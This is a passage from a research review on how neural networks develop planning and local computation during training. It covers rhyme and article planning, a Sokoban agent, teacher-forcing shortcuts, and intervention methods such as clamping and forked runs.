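The order in which a model learns n-grams describes its predictions, whereas interaction locality measures how far a disturbance to one activation spreads. The order therefore doesn't show that disturbances spread further as training continues. In an untrained transformer, attention is spread fairly evenly over the preceding tokens, so a disturbance at one token can slightly change the activations at every later one, though the model's predictions don't yet use this information. During the bigram phase, the model could be mixing distant tokens into its activations while its output depended mainly on the current token. As it learned to use longer contexts, its causal reach might widen, stay the same, or narrow because attention became more selective.

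Attention weights also cannot replace measurements of a head's effect, because attention can fall while the effect grows. Dahiya and Blondin traced the head that suppresses the repeated name in the name-completion task. In Pythia-160M, its attention to the second mention of the name was 0.047 at step 512, fell to 0.009 at step 2,000 and jumped to 0.849 at step 3,000. In Pythia-410M, the head's attention fell from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end of training, while its measured suppression of the repeated name grew more than eightfold.

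## When planning forms

A language model plans when it represents a future output or goal in advance and uses that representation to choose what comes before it. Using a word from 500 tokens back is different because the model is drawing on earlier text. So even if models learn to use longer contexts later in training, this doesn't show whether or when they begin to plan.

### Two conditions for planning

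Researchers have often looked for planning by training probes to predict future tokens from current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is not enough. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict the number three places ahead, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence. They require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

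- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the noun that follows, so this sentence can test both for forward planning and for whether the planned noun affects the word before it.

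In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned similar conditions into a procedure. They look for an SAE feature that promotes a future token, the target, and suppress that feature while the model is still writing an earlier token. They count the feature as planning if suppressing it changes the next token and at least one other token before the target, and also removes the target from the text. If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the target, they call it improvisation.

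In one example from Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B writes Python code to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote "1".

An intervention that changes the next token usually changes the rest of the text too, so in this test the target could disappear even if the feature had nothing to do with it. For example, if a bracket closes early, there is no place for a "1". Replacing one planned word with another gives stronger evidence, because general damage can easily remove a word but is unlikely to produce a specific new one with a sensible sentence leading up to it.

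### Rhymes and articles in finished models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

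Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended with the injected word. A poem about moonlight, for example, continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These results meet both conditions. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may have improvised the others, or their method may have missed the features.

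Gemma-2-2B also completed the carrot line with a rhyme, "a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no features that met their criteria for planning. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. Two models can therefore rhyme equally well on the same line by different means, so measuring rhyming ability over training could not show when planning began.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the choice between "a" and "an". The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. In a similar task about counting dogs, models below 14 billion parameters wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog" even though they could do the arithmetic, so the errors didn't come from failing to find the answer.

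To find the mechanism, they used *transcoders*, which are related to SAEs and reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed to choose it. Both changes also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models seem to have part of the mechanism even though they often choose the wrong article. The same changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models choose by default.

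A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including ones that promote articles.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. The models planned forward but showed little backward planning, which means choosing earlier words to prepare for the rhyme. When steered towards the new rhyme, a model reached it about as often from the original line as from the line written under steering. Backward planning is hard to test in verse, though, since many half-finished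 lines could end in several different rhymes.

### A readable rhyme that most models don't use

A probe can detect a coming rhyme at the line break even when the representation there has no causal effect. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first words of the new line, and this advantage grew with model size.

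They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the completed couplet took the other rhyme when they did this at every layer:

| Model | Replaced at the first line's last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

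Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The other models evidently kept using the last word of the first line while writing the second. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the best single layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break accounted for most of this effect.

The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Even so, the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. But Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it adapted, so the result supports forward planning but is not evidence for or against backward planning.

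The position of an intervention also matters. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), injecting a rhyme feature into Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model wrote the rhyme. A July 2026 correction adds that the line break has no causal effect in either model. We would expect ordinary next-token prediction to produce an effect immediately before a word, so such an effect isn't evidence of a plan.

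### Model size is not training time

The Qwen-3 results compare finished models of different sizes, each with its own weights. They therefore do not establish that a model in training first relies on the common article, then acquires part of a planning mechanism, and finally plans reliably. An early checkpoint of the 14-billion-parameter model might resemble the finished 4-billion-parameter model, or the larger model might go through a stage that none of the smaller models shows.

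Size doesn't predict planning very well either. Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme at the line break, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is demanding to implement, so models may learn it only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their loss. This claim is about training, so comparing models of different sizes can't test it. A direct test would repeat the article experiment on many checkpoints of one model and plot separate curves for whether the noun can be read from the model's activations, whether altering it there changes the noun the model writes, and whether altering it changes the article.

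Nainani and colleagues come a little closer by comparing Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning. The model already planned on some programming tasks before tuning, but less effectively, and they conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. However, they chose only tasks that the tuned model had solved. This selection favours the tuned model wherever the two versions differ, and the gap could be larger on planning tasks just because those tasks are harder. Comparing two late stages also cannot show when planning first arose.

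### A Sokoban agent followed through training

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tracks planning across many checkpoints of an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, where one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learns from rewards and has no explicit model of the game for simulating moves. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

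Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two variables at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also have the value "never". When drawn as arrows on the grid, the values usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the same place. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short path, and its direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long path. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random directions of similar length. Similar interventions on a box's route succeeded in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random directions.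 Unlike many probe directions in language models, these clearly control behaviour.

The agent also improves its plans when it has more time. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra updates. During these updates, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves. In levels where the agent had to foresee the consequences of blocking a corridor, longer corridors required more thinking time. It solved at least half of these levels without extra steps when the corridors had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do so when they had length 14.

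Training lasted 250 million transitions, or single steps in the game. For the first 50 million, Bush and colleagues examined a checkpoint every million transitions and trained new probes on each. Most of the plan representation appeared early, although the probes at 50 million transitions were still somewhat less accurate than those for the finished agent. The ability to refine a plan during thinking time also appeared early, and the checkpoints that had it were the ones that solved more levels when given time to think.

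This is much better evidence than a curve that merely rises, because it links the plan to a behaviour that planning should produce. Still, many abilities improve together early in training, so a shared trend could account for some of the correlation. Bush and colleagues also ran the route interventions only on the finished agent, which leaves open when the arrows began to control its moves. A probe's low score at an early checkpoint may also partly reflect erratic behaviour, since no probe can predict where an agent will step ten moves later if the agent moves almost at random.

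The results don't settle whether local moves came before global plans. An arrow describes a single square, but the push it predicts may be two moves away or forty, and the overall score combines near and distant events. Scoring them separately at every checkpoint would help, as would repeating the corridor test, which could show whether the agent's planning range grew during training.

The agent's method also suggests that planning may not emerge in separate stages. The agent appears to extend routes square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they meet. Once a network has learned to extend a route by one square, repeating that local rule produces a global plan, so the rule and the plan could appear at almost the same point in training. This fits Miyanishi and Morimura's view that HRM and TRM build broad solutions out of repeated local writes.

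Ma and Rui also mention McGrath and colleagues (2022), who found that chess concepts emerge inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. These concepts are weaker evidence about planning than Sokoban routes, because a network can represent a feature of the current position without representing any future move, and AlphaZero's look-ahead comes partly from a search procedure outside the network.

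### How training builds features before they are needed

Next-token training scores each prediction separately, so it is not obvious why a network would compute anything before it becomes useful. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by splitting up the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights.

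Consider the activation at "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". Knowing that "keys" is plural may not help the model predict "to", but three parts of the gradient could still affect whether it represents this:

- The *direct* part comes from the prediction made at "keys" itself and passes through the activation there. If the plural doesn't help to predict "to", this part does little to create the feature.
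- The *pre-cached* part comes from predictions at later positions, which can use the activation at "keys" through attention. An error in predicting "are" can therefore teach the network to store the plural at "keys".
- The *shared* part does not pass through this activation at all. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if detecting plurals helps the prediction at another noun, the network will also detect them here.

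To separate these parts, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which leaves an activation's value unchanged but prevents any gradient from passing through it. Let *L*[*j*] be the loss of the prediction made at position *j*, and *L*ˢᵍ[*j*] the same loss with a stop-gradient at the chosen activation, which is at position *i*. Then

direct = ∇*L*[*i*] − ∇*L*ˢᵍ[*i*]

pre-cached = Σ_{j≠i} (∇*L*[*j*] − ∇*L*ˢᵍ[*j*])

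shared = Σ_j ∇*L*ˢᵍ[*j*]

The stop-gradient terms cancel when the three lines are added, leaving the full gradient.

To explain a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a network and fit a probe to find the feature's direction. They then retrain the network with the same seed and data order. At each step, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature's value towards its value in the finished network.

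They applied this to OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In any position, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The total direct contribution was positive for those squares (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 12.38) and indistinguishable from zero for the others (−4.69 to 2.74). The other squares' pre-cached and shared contributions were positive, so the network still learned about them, though less accurately.

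Another experiment used *myopic training*, which removes the pre-cached part. Small models trained this way on children's stories ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training, but probes could read most grammatical features about equally well in both. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks a token's position in a story. In the ordinary models, pre-caching began to affect this feature only after a transition during training. The method can therefore estimate when later predictions start to shape a feature, which a plot of the feature's strength cannot show.

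The method measures every checkpoint along the feature's final direction, so a gradient that only rotates an existing feature would appear to create it.

Pre-caching also differs from planning. Storing the plural at "keys" helps the model choose "are" later, whereas planning means representing a future word and using it to choose the words before it. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues compared each SAE feature's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than others to a linear predictor of tokens several places ahead. The researchers conclude that future tokens are readable mostly because neighbouring predictions need similar features. If so, a probe for future tokens could improve throughout training even if the model never plans. But this result describes the average feature on ordinary text, so it doesn't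 rule out planning in special cases, such as rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A shortcut that removes the signal for a plan

A network can learn to plan from later predictions only if those predictions depend on the plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which later predictions don't depend on the plan.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several paths of equal length leading out from a central start node. The network receives the graph's edges, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from start to goal one node at a time. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node on the way has just one outgoing edge. The network could choose correctly by tracing the path backwards from the goal.

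The difficulty comes from *teacher forcing*, the standard way of training language models. When the network predicts a node, its input includes all the correct nodes before it, even if the network would have predicted different ones. It can therefore predict the third node by finding the edge that leaves the second, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

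Once the network has learned this local rule, it predicts the later nodes with almost no error, so it stops learning about the route as a whole from them. In Rofin and colleagues' terms, almost no pre-cached gradient is left to build the plan. The remaining error is on the first node. Predicting that node requires a search of several steps, and the network gets no credit for finding part of the route. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also attributes the failure to the weak gradient signal reaching this early decision.

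Suppose there are five paths, each with five nodes after the start. A network that knows only the local rule guesses the first node, with a 20% chance of being right, and predicts the other four perfectly. When it is given the correct earlier nodes, its accuracy is (0.2 + 4) / 5 = 84%. When it generates the whole path itself, it picks a path at random, follows it without a mistake and reaches the goal only 20% of the time. During training, its accuracy would jump as the local rule emerged, but it would never reach the global stage.

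Both transformers and Mamba models failed on new graphs of the same kind as those in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan solved the problem in some settings by training the network to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct nodes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently, but accepts the result as further evidence that teacher forcing is responsible. It treats the extension to more complex planning tasks as a conjecture.

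### A law, a tendency or a product of the objective

On the star graph, a network can learn the local rule and never reach the global stage, so "local first, then global" cannot be a law. When a network does learn both, it plausibly tends to learn the local one first, because language models learn short n-grams before long ones and local rules usually have more examples to learn from. But the Sokoban results don't establish this order for planning, and the language-model results mostly compare finished networks.

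The training objective strongly affects whether a plan forms. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan in ordinary language models too. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the next training input still contains the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. They expect more pressure to plan in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs. The Sokoban agent, whose mistakes affect its later states, fits this idea, but it also differs from language models in its architecture and task.

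Teacher forcing does not completely prevent planning, since Qwen-3 learns to choose "an" and Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Choosing the article is probably easier to learn because the next token depends on the plan, so the direct part of the gradient can train it. In a couplet, many different words could lead to the same rhyme, and the benefit of planning for any one of them is small.

Changing the training objective may also have only a limited effect. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's states before its output share with its states at later tokens. The shared information extended further ahead in tasks that required looking ahead than in tasks where local syntax was enough. Training models to predict several tokens at once only modestly reduced their focus on the next one. Shared information does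 not prove planning, but the result suggests that the task matters at least as much as how many tokens the model is trained to predict at once.

HRM and TRM predict all the cells of a puzzle together, without seeing any of the correct answer, so they cannot use the star-graph shortcut. They could still learn other shortcuts, because a loss on individual cells rewards a maze solver for getting most cells right even when the path is broken. If such a solver never developed global planning, its training might have rewarded planning too little, and its local computations could still be real.

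## Changing the training run to test what a structure does

Suppose locality and accuracy in a maze solver rise over the same thousand training steps. Locality may have raised accuracy, but a third change, such as attention learning to use a cell's position, could have raised both. Saving checkpoints more often would show more precisely when each rose, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

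Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that ablating a structure at every checkpoint still gives only correlational evidence about learning. Each ablation tests whether the network uses the structure at that checkpoint, but not whether the capability developed because the structure formed. To test that, researchers have to change the training run so that the structure forms earlier, later or not at all, and then measure the capability.

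### Induction heads in a single layer

Olsson and colleagues faced this problem with induction heads, which might appear at the same time as in-context learning only because the model has just learned to combine layers. An induction head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Each key normally has to contain information about the token just before its position, which a head in an earlier layer provides.

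Their "smeared key" architecture builds this step into every head:

*k*′[*j*] = σ(α) *k*[*j*] + (1 − σ(α)) *k*[*j* − 1]

Here *k*[*j*] is the ordinary key at position *j*, α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) = 1, the head is ordinary. At lower values, the key also contains the previous token, so one layer is enough for an induction head.

After the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier, as expected if induction heads drive it. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine layers can't explain its result. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but they rate this evidence as weak for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute. The change gives every head access to the previous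 token, which could help with more than induction.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the conclusion in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two one-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% below the ordinary model's.

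It still learned tasks that copying can't solve, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

When Şahin and colleagues computed Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning only for tokens that copying can't predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden rise. So the smeared-key experiment is good evidence that induction heads produce copying, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of in-context learning. Those kinds may still need a few induction heads, since the altered model formed some weak ones. The main comparison used only one seed, although a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

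### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model. It learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as linking a verb to its object. To measure this syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues picked the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest link joined the right pair of words.

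The score spiked about 20,000 steps into training. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but the score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds.

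Chen and colleagues then trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

*L* = *L*(hidden words) + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

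| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When syntactic attention was constantly suppressed, the abrupt improvement in grammar never came. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little too strong. The suppressed model scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing on BLiMP, so it learned a fair amount of grammar some other way, as they partly acknowledge. Promoting syntactic attention did not raise the final BLiMP score, so more of it doesn't seem to help beyond some point.

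The runs with temporary suppression are better evidence of a causal link. Brief suppression made the spike earlier and larger. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and when suppression lasted long enough, there was no spike. Whenever the spike occurred, grammar improved after it, even though the spike's timing varied. A third factor could explain this only if suppression shifted that factor's timing by similar amounts.

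### Clamping one part of a circuit

Singh and colleagues studied a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer that labels pictures of handwritten characters using examples in its input. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for pictures, the right answer is 0. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, as the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence, and then jumped to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

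All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and their effects added up. The strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered accuracy by only a point or two because the others together made up for it. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with just one active head in the second layer. Each learned the task, though somewhat later than the full network, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't needed for the final accuracy.

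To find out why the change is sudden, Singh and colleagues used *clamping*, which fixes part of the computation at its ideal value throughout training while the rest learns. For example, they forced a second-layer head to attend to the correct label from the first step, so the network only had to learn to copy that label to its output. It learned this smoothly. Other clamps separated the circuit into three parts: passing each token's identity to the next position, matching the current picture to an earlier one, and copying the label. Each part developed fairly smoothly when they supplied the other two.

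Three smooth processes can together produce a jump. Suppose a network outputs the product *abc*, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². The gradient pushes *a* upwards with strength (1 − *abc*)*bc*. If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If we clamp *b* and *c* at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. Without the clamp, none of the numbers can grow quickly until the others have grown, and then they all rise together.

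Checkpoints from the ordinary run don't show this. When Singh and colleagues inserted perfect versions of the other parts into those checkpoints, the remaining part still seemed to emerge in a jump, because it had learned slowly at first in that run. Similarly, a sudden rise in the reach of H could come from several gradual changes that depend on one another.

Clamping requires researchers to know the ideal value of each part, which limits it to mechanisms they already understand well. It also works better on activations than on weights. When Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer's weights to those of a trained network with a different seed, the second layer learned much more slowly than it did with first-layer weights from its own seed. The two first layers apparently stored the same information along different directions, which is an example of the correspondence problem.

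### Forking a run from one checkpoint

A *forked run* starts two or more continuations from the same checkpoint and changes a single factor in one of them. The branches share everything up to the fork, so any difference must come from the change or from randomness after that point. Forking at several points can show when a factor matters. Barez and colleagues describe work in which degrading the training data caused permanent deficits if it happened early in training but not if it happened later.

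In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure for language models. They load a checkpoint with its optimizer state, the record of past gradients that the training algorithm keeps, and replay the original batches in order, changing only selected documents. For example, to test whether a model learned the capital of France from documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", they could edit those documents and compare the new checkpoint with the original. A measurable difference is a causal effect of the edit, though the edited documents may not be the only cause. In their studies of factual knowledge and gender bias, documents that mention the relevant terms together did not fully explain the model's behaviour.

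Forks show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) reports that single forks once overestimated an effect about fivefold. Short comparisons can pick up temporary disturbances, and one pair of branches doesn't average over seeds. The paper therefore uses forks to choose which changes to test, then measures their effects by training from scratch with several seeds. Adding a branch that differs only in its data order would show how far two branches drift apart without any intervention.

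Testing many changes this way takes a lot of compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes putting several experiments into one training run, provided that the distribution of each experiment's outcome doesn't depend on whether the others are present. This condition may hold for edits about unrelated facts, but it is less plausible for changes to attention, which affect almost everything the network learns.

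### Larger models and single features

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, tested whether a language model's upper layers settle on attention patterns too early, before the features in the lower layers are stable. In a 270-million-parameter model, they cut the learning rate to a quarter of its normal value for the weights that determine where the upper half of the layers attend, then restored it once the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token. This lowered final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three seeds. A 700-million-parameter model improved by 0.13.

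They also disabled the upper layers' ability to choose where to attend in the finished 270-million-parameter models. This raised perplexity by 146.1 in the ordinary model but by only 17.4 in the altered one, although the altered model had predicted text slightly better before the ablation. Large damage from an ablation therefore shows that a particular network depends on a structure, but a network trained differently may perform as well while depending on it much less.

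The clearest feature-level example in Barez and colleagues' paper comes from fine-tuning. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Steering along this direction during fine-tuning limits how much of the trait the model acquires, presumably because the steering already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. Steering this way from the start of training would be harder, because the feature's direction may not exist yet and could rotate after it forms.

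### Ruling out general damage

Changing a training run early affects every later update. If the network ends up without a capability, the intervention may simply have made it worse at everything.

Şahin and colleagues addressed this by training a third model, leaving the same number of tokens out of the loss but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without the tokens that induction predicts. So losing nearly a third of the training signal can't explain why that model copied so poorly. As a similar control, Zhu and colleagues halved the learning rate for the whole network. Perplexity rose to 31.42, so their gain did not come from slower training in general. They also confirmed that the lower layers' attention to repeated tokens developed at the same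 point as in an ordinary run.

Chen and colleagues did not test a penalty on attention between randomly chosen pairs of words, but their promoted model partly serves as a substitute. It was worse than the suppressed model at predicting hidden words and on GLUE, yet it matched the ordinary model on BLiMP. Evidently a network can get much worse overall and still handle grammar as well. Promotion may have helped with grammar while the general damage hurt it, however, so a random penalty would be a cleaner control.

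General damage also can't explain why a capability appears, as in-context learning did in the one-layer models. In such cases, the change might instead help the network in some broader way.

Chen and colleagues concede that even a well-controlled intervention may act on something closely tied to the structure instead of the structure itself. Interventions can also have surprising side effects. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which adding one person's information to the training data increased a model's memorisation of other people's information by roughly 7.5 times.

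### Training a puzzle solver for or against locality

Miyanishi and Morimura suggest "locality-aware objectives" for future models, such as separate losses for local moves and for matching larger segments. They have not tested any, but hope that these objectives might improve sample efficiency, robustness and transfer. The same idea could test whether locality matters for learning. A simple version of the loss would be

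*L* = *L*(puzzle) + λ*S*

where *S* is the within-H locality score. A positive λ penalises locality and a negative λ rewards it. Each training step would need a second pass with noise at one cell of each puzzle, which would roughly double the cost. For TRM on mazes, that means about 80 hours on an A100 instead of 40.

The existing score would need some changes first. In mazes, its neighbourhoods follow the solution path, so rewarding locality would also give the network hints about the route. Neighbourhoods made of adjacent open cells, which are visible in the solver's input, would avoid this. The score should also leave out the disturbed cell, or the network could earn the reward just by preserving each cell's own state more strongly. A second measurement outside the loss, such as the effect of replacing one cell's state with a state from another maze, could confirm that reach changed. If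 only the trained score changed, stable accuracy would be weak evidence about whether the solver needs locality.

To control for general damage, researchers could apply the same penalty to scrambled neighbourhoods, which give each cell an equal number of randomly chosen neighbours. The two penalties should be about equally strong. Running three seeds each of ordinary training, a reward, a penalty and a scrambled penalty would take about 840 A100 hours.

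The main outcomes would be accuracy on single cells and complete paths, and transfer to mazes of a different size or from a different generator. If the real penalty did much more harm than the scrambled one, that would be good evidence that the solver's learning depends on locality or something closely tied to it. The effect of rewarding locality would be harder to interpret, since promoting syntactic attention made BERT worse overall even though suppressing it also did harm. Forked runs could then start the penalty at different checkpoints to test whether locality matters throughout training or only early on. Class-selective neurons seem to matter only early on in most of ResNet-50.

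## What each possible trajectory would show

Before training a maze solver for or against locality, a researcher would want to know how locality develops in an ordinary run. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured this. Miyanishi and Morimura took all their results from released networks. Rodrigues and Kang, whose paper seems to be the only one so far that cites the interaction-locality study, also took their Sudoku and maze results from released networks.

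### The nearest evidence

Glass and colleagues retrained TRM on mazes for 65,100 steps with two seeds and tested it every 3,255 steps, but they reported only accuracy, which is half of the data needed. Both seeds reached at least 94% at their best checkpoint. One finished at 93.8% and the other at 72.1%, so accuracy curves can differ a lot between runs.

*TACIT* (2026) offers a tentative answer to whether local moves come before global plans, using a different kind of maze solver trained on a million examples. It proposes that around epoch 25 the model shifts from learning local features to learning global structure. The learning curve has phases with different rates of improvement, but these can't show how far information travels inside the network.

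TRM is a *looped transformer*, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave such models the links of a 16-node ring in random order and asked which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. One model applied a block of four layers eight times. Probes showed that it advanced roughly one node per loop, while the same probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance. The researchers then replaced the model's state with the state from a run with a different starting node. In two of three seeds, doing this after the second loop made the model always give the other run's answer.

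A training study could follow this pattern closely because every intermediate step has a known correct answer. But Sesodia and colleagues analysed only finished models, and their training schedule would have to change. They trained on single steps for the first 7,000 updates and phased in longer walks until update 30,000, so short-range computation would come first regardless of the network's own tendency.

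Miyanishi and Morimura also ask whether TRM's locality emerges only after stable iterative routines appear. Some stability may be present before training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looped randomly initialised networks and found that, with most types of normalisation, the states settled if the network received the input again on every loop. Without the repeated input, none of the networks was stable. TRM also receives the puzzle repeatedly, at its low-level updates.

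*Solve the Loop* (2026) cites the same study for the observation that such fixed points emerge only late in ordinary looped training. Both findings could be true if training first disrupts the initial stability and later restores it, or if they concern different architectures. A TRM study should therefore measure convergence from step 0. It should also measure the size of the states, because Blayney and colleagues found that in one kind of untrained network the state only seemed to converge. It kept growing, so each loop changed its direction less.

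### Retraining TRM on mazes

The original training code for mazes needs a correction. It creates extra training examples by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its marked path. But a maze can have several shortest paths, and the dataset marks the one its tie-breaking rule selects. A rotated path can violate that rule. Glass and colleagues found that training on these inconsistent paths lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they recomputed the path for every transformed maze, TRM reached 94.5% at its best checkpoint.

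Part of that drop may come from the scoring. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that some of TRM's maze answers differ from the reference path but are still valid solutions. An experimenter should therefore record the share of valid paths as well as exact matches and single-cell accuracy.

At Miyanishi and Morimura's figure of about 40 A100 hours per maze run, five ordinary runs and five control runs would take about 400 A100 hours. Training time depends on the setup. *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) reports 10.93 hours for its own TRM baseline on an A100.

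A maze-solving TRM has only 6.82 million weights, so storage is hardly a constraint. A reasonable schedule would save step 0, every power of two from 1 to 512, then every 100 steps to 5,000, and every 1,000 after that, for 116 checkpoints in all. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) retrained four small Pythia models because the public checkpoints were too sparse to capture mechanisms as they formed.

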